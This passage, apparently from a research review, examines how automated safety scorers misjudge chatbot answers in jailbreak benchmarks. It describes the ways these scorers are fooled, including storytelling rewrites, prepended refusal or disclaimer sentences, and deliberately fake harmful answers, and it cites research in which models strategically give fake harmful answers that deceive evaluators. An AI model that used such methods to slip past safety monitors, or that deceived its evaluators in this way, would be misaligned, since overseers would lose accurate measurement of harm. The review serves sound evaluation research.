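Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, show how much answers that are easy to judge can inflate agreement. They attacked two older Llama chatbots with GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to a request. They labelled all 1,040 answers and found only 48 harmful. They also ran eight evaluators on the answers, including keyword matching, small scorers and prompted judges. All eight gave the same verdict on 928 answers, nearly all of them safe. The other 112 answers included 39 of the 48 harmful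 ones.

The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels on 97.4% of answers, up from 93.2% in its original validation, but an evaluator that labeled every answer safe would have reached 95.4%. The classifier caught only 56% of the harmful answers, missing 21, and wrongly flagged 6 safe ones. On the 112 disputed answers, its accuracy was roughly 80%. Removing the disputed answers to get cleaner labels, as Jeon and colleagues did, would have removed most of the harmful answers and nearly all of the classifier's errors.

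Llama Guard 3 did much better on this set than on HAJailBench, with a kappa of 0.79 compared with about zero. It missed 3 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 20 safe ones. Part of the difference may come from how each team ran the model. HAJailBench also contains many answers to more recent attacks that persuade a chatbot over several turns, whereas most answers to GCG were plain refusals.

The human labels in Wan and colleagues' study come from one annotator, who counted fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly do damage. Some of the HarmBench classifier's 21 misses may therefore reflect different definitions of harm, but 16 of them were answers from one chatbot, Llama 3, mostly to requests for fake news or fake reviews. By the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3. By the classifier's labels, the rates were 4.4% and 1.9%,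 so a researcher who relied on it might have concluded that the newer chatbot was more than twice as resistant to the attack.

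## Controlled experiments: the same content in different wording

The HarmBench classifier's 16 misses on Llama 3's answers may reflect a different definition of harm, or the classifier may have scored those answers as harmless because of how Llama 3 writes. Comparing verdicts with labels can't separate these explanations, because the answers differ in both content and wording. Researchers can separate them by changing an answer's wording, keeping its content the same and running the scorer again.

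Two versions with the same content should get the same label, so a scorer that labels them differently is wrong about one of them, even if people disagree about which label is right.

High agreement with human labels doesn't rule out such mistakes. Suppose a test contains 500 safe answers, 475 of which open with an apology, and 500 harmful answers, 10 of which do. A program that flags every answer without an apology classifies 475 + 490 = 965 of the 1,000 answers correctly, and its 96.5% accuracy is better than the HarmBench classifier's original 93.2%. But if someone puts an apology in front of every harmful answer, the program misses all 500. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) makes the same point about real datasets: if most of the safe answers contain an apology, good agreement can't show whether a judge recognises safety or just apologies.

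The design has two limits. Changing the wording may also change the content, so researchers have to check that it hasn't. Researchers also choose the new wording themselves, so an experiment can show that a scorer misses harm in stories without showing how often chatbots tell stories.

### Rewriting the whole answer

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four scorers on 100 human-labelled answers from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrote each answer as bullet points, as a formal news report and as a story, with instructions to keep the meaning, keywords and information. A person then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the original ones for all the bullet-point versions and stories, and for 99% of the news reports.

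Bullet points made little difference to missed harm. The news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses, from 12% to 24%, but moved the other scorers by two points at most. Storytelling had the largest effect:

| Scorer | Harmful answers missed | Safe answers flagged | Share of all 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 55% → 39% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 30% → 17% |
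| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 55% → 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 54% → 58% |

*Original wording → storytelling. The last column follows from the other two.*

People called half of the answers harmful in both versions. A benchmark that used the HarmBench classifier would still show 16 points less harm from a chatbot that told stories than from one that gave the same information plainly. A benchmark that used Llama Guard 3 would show slightly more harm from the storytelling chatbot.

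There are only 50 harmful answers, so each one counts for two percentage points. The HarmBench classifier's misses rose from 6 to 18. Even if it had also caught all 6 answers it missed before, a split as uneven as 18 new misses to 6 corrections would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The evidence on WildGuard is weaker, since its misses rose from 1 to 6, and Llama Guard 3's result changed by a single answer.

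The human check shows that harmful answers stayed harmful and safe ones stayed safe, but the answers may not have stayed equally harmful. In one published example, a plain list of ways to infiltrate a government agency becomes a tale full of wolves, webs and whispers, which still contains the methods but makes them harder to find. If rewriting made some answers less useful to a criminal, a scorer with a stricter definition of harm could reasonably change its label.

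Eiras and colleagues also tested text written to mislead the scorers, and in the worst case a scorer labeled every harmful answer safe.

### Adding a sentence to an unchanged answer

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) took 600 replies from JailbreakBench's published attack results, 300 harmful and 300 refusals, and placed a fixed piece of text before or after each one, leaving the reply itself unchanged. Six of the nine additions made harmful replies sound safer, and three made refusals sound dangerous.

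Five of the additions, such as a disclaimer or a moral lecture, changed only the tone. The other four also made a claim, for example that the answer served an educational purpose. The researchers reported the two kinds separately because an added claim arguably changes what a reply says.

They ran eight automatic judges: a keyword program, five set-ups of prompted general-purpose models, and two safety-trained models, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard. For most of the judges, they also measured how often the verdict changed across three runs on the same reply. Without this baseline, random variation could be mistaken for an effect of wording. The flip rate is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the addition.

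| Judge | Disagrees with itself | Flips: tone only | Flips: refusal sentence first | Flips: educational purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 0.5% | 2.1% | 19.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, strict prompt | 0.5% | 0.6% or less | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.6% or less | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 0.6% or less | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 0.6% or less | 3.5% | 3.5% |
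| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most judges' verdicts hardly changed. DeepSeek's verdicts changed no more often than its ordinary inconsistency would produce, so the changes are not evidence of an effect. GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 had clear but different weaknesses. Repeated scoring would not have helped Llama Guard 4, because adding the educational claim changed its verdict to safe on all three readings for 11.9% of harmful replies.

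The tone-only effects are small and less certain. Both vulnerable judges changed their verdicts several times more often than they did on repeat runs of the same text. However, no single tone-only addition produced a significant shift towards missed harm once the researchers corrected for testing nine additions. Some additions improved detection. With a moralising ending, Llama Guard 4 caught 16 harmful replies it had previously missed, and it missed none that it had previously caught.

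Two annotators, one of them an author, checked 100 of the flips. They confirmed all 44 flips on harmful replies as mistakes by the judge. In ten of the 56 flips on refusals, the benchmark's label was wrong, because the supposed refusal contained usable harmful content.

GPT-4o-mini's results also show how much a prompted judge depends on its instructions. The general prompt already included instructions to ignore tone and to count a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe. A shorter prompt, limited to specific, usable harmful content, cut the flips from 19.9% to 1.7%. This dependence can also make measurements inconsistent. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model twelve versions of a grading prompt, and the measured harm rate of the chatbot DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. A scorer with a fixed input format avoids that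 source of variation, but fixing a weakness in it may require retraining rather than a change to the prompt.

Zhou and colleagues also wanted to know whether the additions change which chatbot looks safest. They couldn't tell, because the ranking was unstable before they added anything. The judges disagreed about which of the four chatbots was safest. When the researchers redrew the sample of replies at random, six of the seven model-based judges stuck with their original choice in only 39% to 85% of the draws. The chatbots' measured harm rates were all between 93% and 100%, too close to rank reliably with this sample.

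### Why the two experiments give different pictures

No judge appears in both studies. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the HarmBench classifier, ShieldGemma or WildGuard, the three scorers that storytelling affected most. Only one of their judges, Llama Guard 4, is a compact trained scorer like the four that Eiras and colleagues tested, and it was one of the two vulnerable judges. Their finding that most judges were hardly affected therefore applies mainly to prompted models.

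The changes also differ in strength. Rewriting an answer as a story replaces most of its words and removes its numbered steps, so a scorer that relies on those features has little left to detect. Adding a sentence leaves those features in place, so the sentence has to outweigh them to change the score. Rewriting is probably closer to the difference between two real chatbots, whose answers seldom differ by only one sentence. But it is also more likely to change the content by accident, so the 24-point rise in the HarmBench classifier's misses may overstate the effect of style.

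Sample size explains some of the rest. In a test with 50 harmful answers, a 2% flip rate is one answer, so Llama Guard 3 could appear stable under restyling and still have a weakness as small as the one that changes in tone alone exposed in Llama Guard 4.

### Apologies in side-by-side comparisons

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested another kind of evaluator, using eleven models prompted to compare two answers and choose the safer one or declare a tie. In one test, the judges compared an answer with a copy that differed only in opening with an apology and a refusal, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points. Cohere's Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points, while the larger Command R Plus was almost neutral.

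In a second, more realistic test, the judges compared answers from two different chatbots, and the researchers added the apology to all of one chatbot's answers. This raised that chatbot's win rate by up to 15 points. The effect was smaller than in the first test, presumably because real pairs of answers differ in other ways that also influence the verdict. Changing which answer came first moved win rates by up to 29 points. Scorers avoid this problem because they read one answer at a time.

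A judge's agreement with people did not predict how much an apology would affect its choices. Llama 3 70B matched the human choice most often, on 71% of pairs, but preferred the apologetic copy by 66 points. Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement, at 62%, but was the least affected. A developer who chose a judge by human agreement alone would have picked Llama 3 70B, the wrong judge for comparing a chatbot that apologises with one that doesn't.

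### What scorers learn from correct labels

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) looked in the training data for the reason an apology affects a safety verdict. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "unharmful". Those labels may all be correct, but the set has no examples of an answer that refuses and then helps anyway. A scorer can therefore fit the labels equally well by learning that refusals are safe or by learning that harmful content is harmful.

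To find out which rule scorers had learned, the researchers put a refusal sentence in front of harmful answers without changing the answers. They also tried neutral sentences, such as a fact about the capital of France, to see whether any added text had the same effect. Each figure below is the share of 282 harmful answers that a scorer had correctly flagged but then passed as safe after at least one of three added sentences.

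| Scorer | Refusals in its training data | Refusal sentence | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7 billion) | Never harmful | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner (1 billion) | Harmful in 0.6% of cases | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner (8 billion) | Harmful in 0.6% of cases | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (8 billion) | Part of a wider range of safe answers | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (4 billion) | Part of a wider range of safe answers | 4.9% | 3.6% |

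WildGuard originally caught 67% of these harmful answers. The most effective single sentence made it miss more than half of those. The fragment "fulfill your request" changed no verdicts, while the complete refusal that contained it changed 21%, so the words alone were not responsible. WildGuard had been the most accurate of the four scorers in the restyling experiment and had performed well on bullet points and news, so stability under one change of wording does not reliably predict stability under another.

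The training data for the two Nemotron scorers included 5,200 additional safe answers, many of which explained a danger or suggested an alternative instead of just refusing. This fits the idea that a narrow range of safe examples causes the weakness, but doesn't prove it, because the scorers also differ in their base models and training methods. Size also seems to matter. In the three families that Feng and colleagues tested at two sizes, the smaller version lost 6 to 7 points more on average.

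Human-labelled data can teach similar shortcuts. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied toxicity classifiers built on the encoders BERT and RoBERTa and trained on a large set of online comments. The researchers used a language model to remove surface patterns from comments, such as identity words, interjections or frequent use of "you", while trying to preserve the meaning. The classifiers' predictions shifted for all ten patterns they tested, though one of the ten was derogatory language, which a toxicity classifier should respond to.

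The BERT classifier's average accuracy was 93%. The researchers divided comments by whether they were toxic and which of eight identities they mentioned. In the worst of these groups, accuracy was only 59%. Retraining the last layer on more balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy to 72% and lowered the average by less than two points. A developer who compared only average accuracy would have chosen the original classifier.

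Shortcuts also produce many correct verdicts, so removing them can introduce new errors. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) studied scorers that classify users' prompts. In WildGuard's training data, the question mark and words such as "What" and "How" were among the strongest signs of a safe prompt, while harmful prompts tended to be commands. The researchers estimated how much the words alone influenced WildGuard by shuffling each prompt into nonsense and scoring it again, then subtracted that influence from the original score. As they removed more of the effect of words associated with harm, average precision on six benchmarks rose from 69% to 75%, but recall fell from 94% to 86%.

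### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a scorer to give paraphrases the same score. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tried this on six scorers from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. Before this training, the scorers changed their verdict on at least one paraphrase for fewer than 1% of the answers they had confidently rated safe. For answers confidently rated unsafe, the figure was between 36% and 75%, though these groups were probably very small, since some of the values were round, such as 75% and 60%.

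Some of the changed verdicts may have been right, because not every paraphrase kept the original meaning. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, people had rated only 64% of the pairs it accepted as nearly equivalent. One published pair turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is a different instruction. Llama Guard 3's safety score rose from 0.21 for the first version to 0.90 for the second, and a careful human reader might also have found the second more innocent.

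The researchers trained the scorer to give every paraphrase in a set the same target score. Using the average of the scorer's own ratings as the target nearly eliminated changed verdicts in some cases by pushing scores towards safe, but accuracy on human-labelled answers fell. A more cautious target, which usually leaned towards the less safe ratings, reduced the larger Llama Guard 3's average rate of changed verdicts from 45% to 25% and raised its accuracy from 72% to 75%.

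A low flip rate means little on its own, because a scorer that called everything safe would never flip. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in prompted judges that rated advice in fields such as finance. Command A gave matching safety verdicts 98.7% of the time across translations of the same answer into five languages, but its Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09, because it gave nearly every answer the same verdict.

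Feng and colleagues tried to stop added refusal sentences from making scorers miss harmful answers, and they checked both consistency and accuracy. They identified the parts of each scorer that contributed most to the problem and switched them off without retraining the rest. Across seven scorers, the average share of harmful answers missed because of an added refusal sentence fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while average F1 on the original answers barely changed. For WildGuard, the share fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, but the scorer still missed 28% of the unaltered harmful answers.

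## Human re-labelling of answers produced by new attacks and new models

In the rewording experiments, researchers changed an answer's style but kept its content. New attacks and new chatbots change both, so checking a scorer on their answers requires new human labels.

### Four scorers on attacked chatbots

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit with 6,642 human labels. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open chatbots, ranging from Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to Qwen3 with 32 billion. They used five attack methods. One just repeats the request, another makes up to 10,000 tries per request, and a third uses a scorer's verdicts to guide its search.

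Labellers saw the original request and the answer, and rated the answer from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 (partial compliance) or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired people through the company Labelbox to label the other 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with the labellers 95% of the time on whether an answer was harmful.

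They then tested four published safety scorers: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The test used 2,746 answers, chosen so that half were harmful and half harmless for every pairing of attack and chatbot. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and three of the four scorers were right only 51% to 59% of the time. The HarmBench classifier had agreed with 93.2% of its developers' labels, but in this test it correctly judged only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

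A different threshold would not have helped much, because JailJudge's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's answers was at best 0.64. For the attack that uses a scorer's verdicts, it was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

Combining the scorers did not solve the problem, because they made many of the same mistakes. For three of the four scorers, accuracy dropped to between 17% and 30% on answers that the other three all got wrong. On some requests the scorers were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Voting would have helped little even if their mistakes had been unrelated, since a majority vote of three scorers that are each right 55% of the time is right only 57% of the time.

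These errors affected the comparison between attacks. The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by precision, the share of flagged answers that people also called harmful. In their main example, the attack that tries up to 10,000 times had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. This fits the earlier formula for repeated tries, in which more attempts produce more false successes.

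### What the coin flip refers to

The paper's main claim is that such judges perform "only slightly better than a random coin-flip" in tests of deliberate attacks. This is true of the answers in the test, but the way the researchers selected those answers made them unusually hard to classify. They first ran a fifth scorer, a small model released with the StrongREJECT benchmark, over all the answers, and people labelled only the ones it flagged. Most attacks fail, so this spared people from reading many refusals, but it also filled the sample with that scorer's false alarms.

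People rejected nearly four in five of the StrongREJECT scorer's flags, judging 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmless. The paper obscures this by swapping two percentages. It gives the 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the sample and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%.

An invented example shows how much this selection can change a scorer's measured accuracy. Suppose a set of chatbot answers contains 500 harmful ones and 9,500 safe ones. Two scorers each catch 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones, so each is right on about 95% of all answers. The first scorer flags 450 harmful answers and 475 safe ones, and people label only those 925. If the two scorers tend to make the same mistakes, the second might also flag 380 of the 475 safe answers. If it catches 405 of the 450 harmful ones, it is right on 500 of the 925 labelled answers (405 harmful and 95 safe), or 54%.

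The scorers could therefore still be highly accurate on ordinary traffic, which the researchers did not measure, even though they performed near chance in the audit. The audit also doesn't show how much harm the scorers miss overall, because nobody labelled the answers that the StrongREJECT scorer passed.

Still, the selected answers determine the results of many attack benchmarks. When an attack makes many tries, one flagged answer is enough to count it as a success, even if the scorer classified thousands of refusals correctly. A precision of 22% is therefore a serious problem for these benchmarks.

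The selection also weakens the finding that people rated answers from late in an attack as no more harmful than answers from early in it. That finding could mean the attacks were improving their scores without producing more harm. But as the researchers point out, the StrongREJECT filter had probably removed most of the early refusals, so the early answers in the sample were more harmful than early answers usually are.

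### Audits that include the answers a scorer passed

Two annotators in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) labelled every answer in an audit, including those the automatic judge had not flagged. They did not see the judge's verdicts, and they settled their disagreements before comparing their labels with the judge's. The judge counted 54.9% of the answers as successful attacks, while the annotators counted 29.7%. False positives made up 25.9% of all answers and false negatives 0.7%. The judge caught about 98% of the harmful answers but also flagged 37% of the safe ones, so only about half of its flags were right. This supports the claim that automatic judges can badly inflate attack success rates, and it avoids the selection problem because the annotators labelled every answer.

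Other audits found errors in the opposite direction. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), people labelled 600 attempted attacks, and a set of three automated evaluators agreed with them on 89.0%. The evaluators missed 23.6% of the real successes, while their false positive rate was below 3% in every field except chemical threats, where it reached 7.6%. The miss rate ranged from 11.4% in cybersecurity to 33% in biology. If attacks truly succeeded 30% of the time in both fields, the misses alone would lower the measured rates to about 27% in cybersecurity and 20% in biology.

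Different scorers can overestimate or underestimate the harm rate on the same set of answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges on 596 human-labelled answers from HarmBench's validation set, about 45% of them harmful. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 84% and a recall of 97%, so it would report a harm rate of about 52%. Three prompted judges had recalls between 6% and 65%, and the one with the lowest recall would report a harm rate of about 3%.

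Readers therefore can't tell from a published success rate alone whether it is too high or too low. Comparisons between attacks are no more reliable. For attacks that use languages with little training data, Nguyen and colleagues found a mean success rate of 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a prompted judge that had a detailed scoring guide. They had no human labels for this comparison, but the keyword figure is probably too high, because a list of refusal phrases is unlikely to recognise refusals in a language it doesn't cover.

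### Public prompts and newly written ones

A scorer might do well on published test prompts because its developers trained it on them or on close copies. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of this in ten guard models, the scorers that companies use to screen users' prompts. Young tested them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones, without any chatbot answers. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, the highest score of the ten, but only 33.8% of the new ones.

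Besides being older, the public set has a larger share of harmless prompts: about 500 of 1,300, compared with 10 of 145 in the new set. A scorer that passes almost everything will therefore do better on the public set even if it is equally bad at detecting harm in both. Young also reports each scorer's accuracy on all harmless and all harmful prompts, so we can estimate how many harmful prompts each scorer caught in each set.

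| Scorer | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

*The last two columns are estimates. They assume that each scorer did equally well on public and new harmless prompts.*

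The different mix accounts for most of Llama Guard 3's 26-point fall but none of Qwen3Guard's. Young recommends Granite Guardian 3.2 for use against new attacks because its accuracy fell least, by 6.5 points. But a small fall doesn't show that a scorer is accurate, since one that flagged prompts at random would have no fall either. Granite Guardian caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones.

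The three most accurate scorers still show a large fall. This could be because they memorised the public benchmarks or because the new prompts are harder. Most of the public harmful prompts that Young quotes ask for something plainly illegal, while many of the new ones give a plausible professional reason for asking. Some of Young's harmful labels on the new prompts are also debatable. One of these prompts asks what processes a company has for detecting subtle damage to machinery, and another tells the chatbot to ignore the returns policy and explain how to get a refund on an eight-month-old purchase. Young reports a kappa of 0.89 between annotators on the new prompts, so the annotators labelled them consistently. But a scorer whose policy covers weapons, crime and abuse may be applying that policy correctly when it marks a question about refunds as safe.

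*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) provides evidence that phrasing matters by itself. The researchers took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of each with the same intent. The safety monitors they tested, which included text classifiers, mostly missed the requests that a chatbot would answer. All three versions came from the same public requests, so unfamiliar topics can't explain the misses.

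To measure the effect of memorisation alone, a researcher would need new prompts that are as blunt as the public ones and labelled by people under each scorer's own policy. Young's set was not designed for this, and Young acknowledges that the gap does not prove that the scorers were trained on the test prompts. The cause of Qwen3Guard's fall is therefore uncertain, but the fall is far larger than the margin of error, which is about 8 points on 145 prompts.

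Young also found that two generative scorers sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron scorer did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. In one case, Granite Guardian wrote the requested fake news article. An encoder with a classification head can't fail this way because it can only output a score.

### Answers that sound harmful but do not work

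*A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the chatbot complied, even if the instructions would fail in practice. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that some leading chatbots respond to harmful requests with deliberately flawed answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle errors or are otherwise harmless in practice. This tendency varies unpredictably, even within one family of models. More capable models produce more convincing fakes, and these fooled every output-based scorer the researchers tested.

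Papernotes' summary of *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes two experiments. In the first, the researchers told more than 80 models that they had to sacrifice honesty, helpfulness or harmlessness when answering a harmful request. Grok 3 rarely chose to sacrifice honesty, while Grok 4 often did. In the second, they instructed models to write fake harmful answers, removed any refusals and gave the remaining answers to scorers including the HarmBench classifier, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard. Llama Guard flagged the fewest fakes, but only because it also misses a lot of real harm.

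The second experiment shows that scorers can't recognise fakes, but it doesn't measure how common fakes are in an ordinary benchmark, because the models were instructed to write them. A chatbot that often produced fakes would get a high attack success rate while giving attackers little they could use.

Panfilov and colleagues could detect the fakes with a linear probe on the chatbot's internal representations. According to Papernotes, the probe flagged more than 99% of the fake answers and fewer than 5% of ordinary ones. It is hard to verify that a fake weapons recipe is wrong, so the researchers also tested the probe on maths problems with known answers, rewritten with harmful themes. Outside auditors can't use this method on a closed chatbot without the developer's help, because they can't access its internal representations.

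For *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to write similar answers, meant to look harmful to weak automatic judges but be useless in practice. In one, the first step in making malware is to tap the left Ctrl key three times. Six AI safety researchers from outside the team rated samples of these answers, and of genuinely harmful ones, for how much usable guidance they gave.

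| Evaluator | Genuinely harmful answers | Deliberately useless answers |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 96.2% flagged | 90.6% flagged |
| WildGuard | 92.3% flagged | 94.9% flagged |
| StrongREJECT scorer | 93.9% flagged | 84.3% flagged |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, told to look for usable help | 78.2% flagged | 36.1% flagged |
| People, usefulness from 0 to 4 | 3.38 | 1.50 |

WildGuard flagged the useless answers slightly more often than the real ones. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard separated the two groups much better, but its prompt included a warning about deliberately useless replies, which an ordinary benchmark's judge wouldn't have. The label "useless" is also not quite accurate. The human ratings averaged 1.50 rather than 0 and varied widely, so some of the flagged replies probably contained usable guidance.

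The same paper includes a human check of newly trained chatbots, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not cover. The researchers started from a version of Qwen3 8B with an existing defence against attacks and trained another version to prefer useless replies over harmful ones whenever the defence failed. Under attack, the average human rating for usable guidance fell from 1.95 to 0.84, partly because refusals rose from 25% to 57% of the rated outputs. The attack success rate fell from 65% to 53% according to the HarmBench classifier, but only from 97% to 94% according to WildGuard. A developer relying on WildGuard would have seen almost no benefit from the training, although the human ratings showed a large one.

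### Compliance or real harm

*A Coin Flip for Safety* and *Strategic Dishonesty* both conclude that scorers flag too many answers as harmful, but they define false positives differently. The first counts useless instructions as harmful if the chatbot complied, and the second does not.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers to harmful requests. It refuses 60 times, gives working instructions 15 times and gives useless instructions 25 times. One scorer flags all 40 answers that contain instructions, and another flags only the 15 whose instructions work.

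| Scorer | Reported rate | If compliance is harmful | If only working help is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every attempt | 40% | No errors | 25 false positives |
| Flags only working help | 15% | 25 false negatives | No errors |

Neither scorer made a mistake about the text. A human audit would still find one of them badly wrong, depending on the labellers' instructions.

For the same reason, researchers can't add up the false positives from the two studies. The 5,205 harmless answers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were refusals, evasions and other answers that did not comply, and the labellers counted failed attempts to help as harmful. If they had required real harm, they would have labelled some of the 1,437 harmful answers harmless too, and the StrongREJECT scorer's precision on that sample would have been below 22%.

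Compliance and real harm are useful standards for different purposes. Compliance shows whether a chatbot's safety training held, and people without specialist knowledge can usually judge it. It also doesn't give a chatbot a better score for being incompetent. A weak chatbot that tries to help with every request but always gets the details wrong has a real-harm rate of zero, but its more capable successor could be dangerous if it complied just as often. Real harm is closer to what the public worries about, but often only an expert can tell whether the instructions would work.

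*AI Security Leaderboard* uses a standard between the two. Its labellers, who were not subject specialists, counted an answer as a success only if it was in a usable form and relevant to the attacker's goal. Answers to technical requests also had to be specific and consistent enough for an expert to check. This standard excludes vague answers and obvious nonsense, but a well-written but incorrect answer would still pass.

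The treatment of partial help can also change the result. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts answers that people labelled "partially successful" as harmful, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* does the same with partial compliance. If these answers were counted as harmless instead, some correct flags would become false positives. A published error rate therefore means little unless the human labelling standard is stated with it.

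### What the proposed repairs leave out

One repair in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is to collect several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has a 22% chance of being right and the chances are independent, at least one of five flagged answers is truly harmful 71% of the time, and at least one of ten 92% of the time. But the scorers in the study were consistently wrong about some requests, so all ten flags on a request may repeat the same mistake. A person has to read at least some of the answers to find out.

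Another repair is to multiply the success rate by precision. This removes false positives but doesn't add the harm that the scorer missed. In the earlier notation, the measured rate is *q*, the true rate is *p* and the detection rate is *s*. Precision is *sp*/*q*, so

corrected rate = *q* × (*sp* / *q*) = *sp*

The corrected rate equals the true rate only if the scorer catches every harmful answer. In Wan and colleagues' test, the HarmBench classifier caught 56% of harmful answers, so this correction would have given just over half the true rate. A correct estimate also divides by *s*, the share of harmful answers the scorer catches, and measuring *s* requires human labels on answers that the scorer judged harmless.

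As with the earlier corrections, researchers have to measure precision separately for each attack and chatbot, because multiplying every attack's success rate by the same number can't correct an unfair ranking. The researchers had at least 105 labels for each pair. With 105 labels and a precision of 22%, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so an attack with a raw success rate of 80% could have a corrected rate anywhere from about 11% to 24%. Many published differences between attacks are smaller than that range.

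The researchers also offer an easier test set, ReliableBench, made of the 41 requests out of 100 on which the four scorers were most accurate. Average accuracy rises to 70%, from a baseline the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Some of this gain is probably luck, because the balanced set has about 27 answers per request, too few to measure accuracy on each request precisely. Even if all 100 requests were equally hard to judge, choosing the 41 with the best results would raise the average by roughly 5 to 9 points. Testing the scorers on new answers to the same 41 requests would show how much of the gain is real.

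Even if the improvement is real, it would come from dropping 59 kinds of harmful request from the test. A chatbot could then become worse at refusing those requests without any change in its result. The researchers suggest that subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, so an easier test may provide little information about the harms where independent measurement is most needed.

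Their other dataset, JudgeStressTest, contains 971 answers on which at most one of the four scorers matched the human label. Developers can use it to check whether a new scorer avoids the mistakes these four share. They cannot use it to compare a new scorer's overall accuracy with that of the original four, because the researchers chose answers that most of the four got wrong. The first filter also applies to this dataset, so it contains no harmful answers that the StrongREJECT scorer missed.

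## Studies over time: new attacks, changed definitions and retrained scorers

An audit measures a scorer's errors on one set of answers at one moment. Few researchers have followed a scorer, or a fixed set of texts, for the months or years needed to learn how quickly those errors grow.

### Ten months of jailbreak prompts

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated from February to December 2023. The jailbreaks are reusable texts that a user can combine with any harmful request, such as instructions to act as a chatbot in an unrestricted "developer mode". The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to recognise these prompts, using only the first month of data, and did not update it afterwards. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% nine months later.

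The researchers also retrained the detector every week without new human labels. They had the current detector label that week's prompts, added those labels to the training data as if they were correct, and used the retrained detector the following week. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, this reduced the miss rate over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on correct labels did no better.

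Self-labelling worked because the attacks changed slowly. The detector's confidence on jailbreaks fell gradually, so each week it still recognised nearly all the new ones, and training on them prepared it for the slightly different attacks of the next week. The method requires a detector accurate enough to label its own training data, and weaker detectors gained little or got worse.

| Detector and initial training data | Never retrained | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, correct labels |
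|---|---|---|---|
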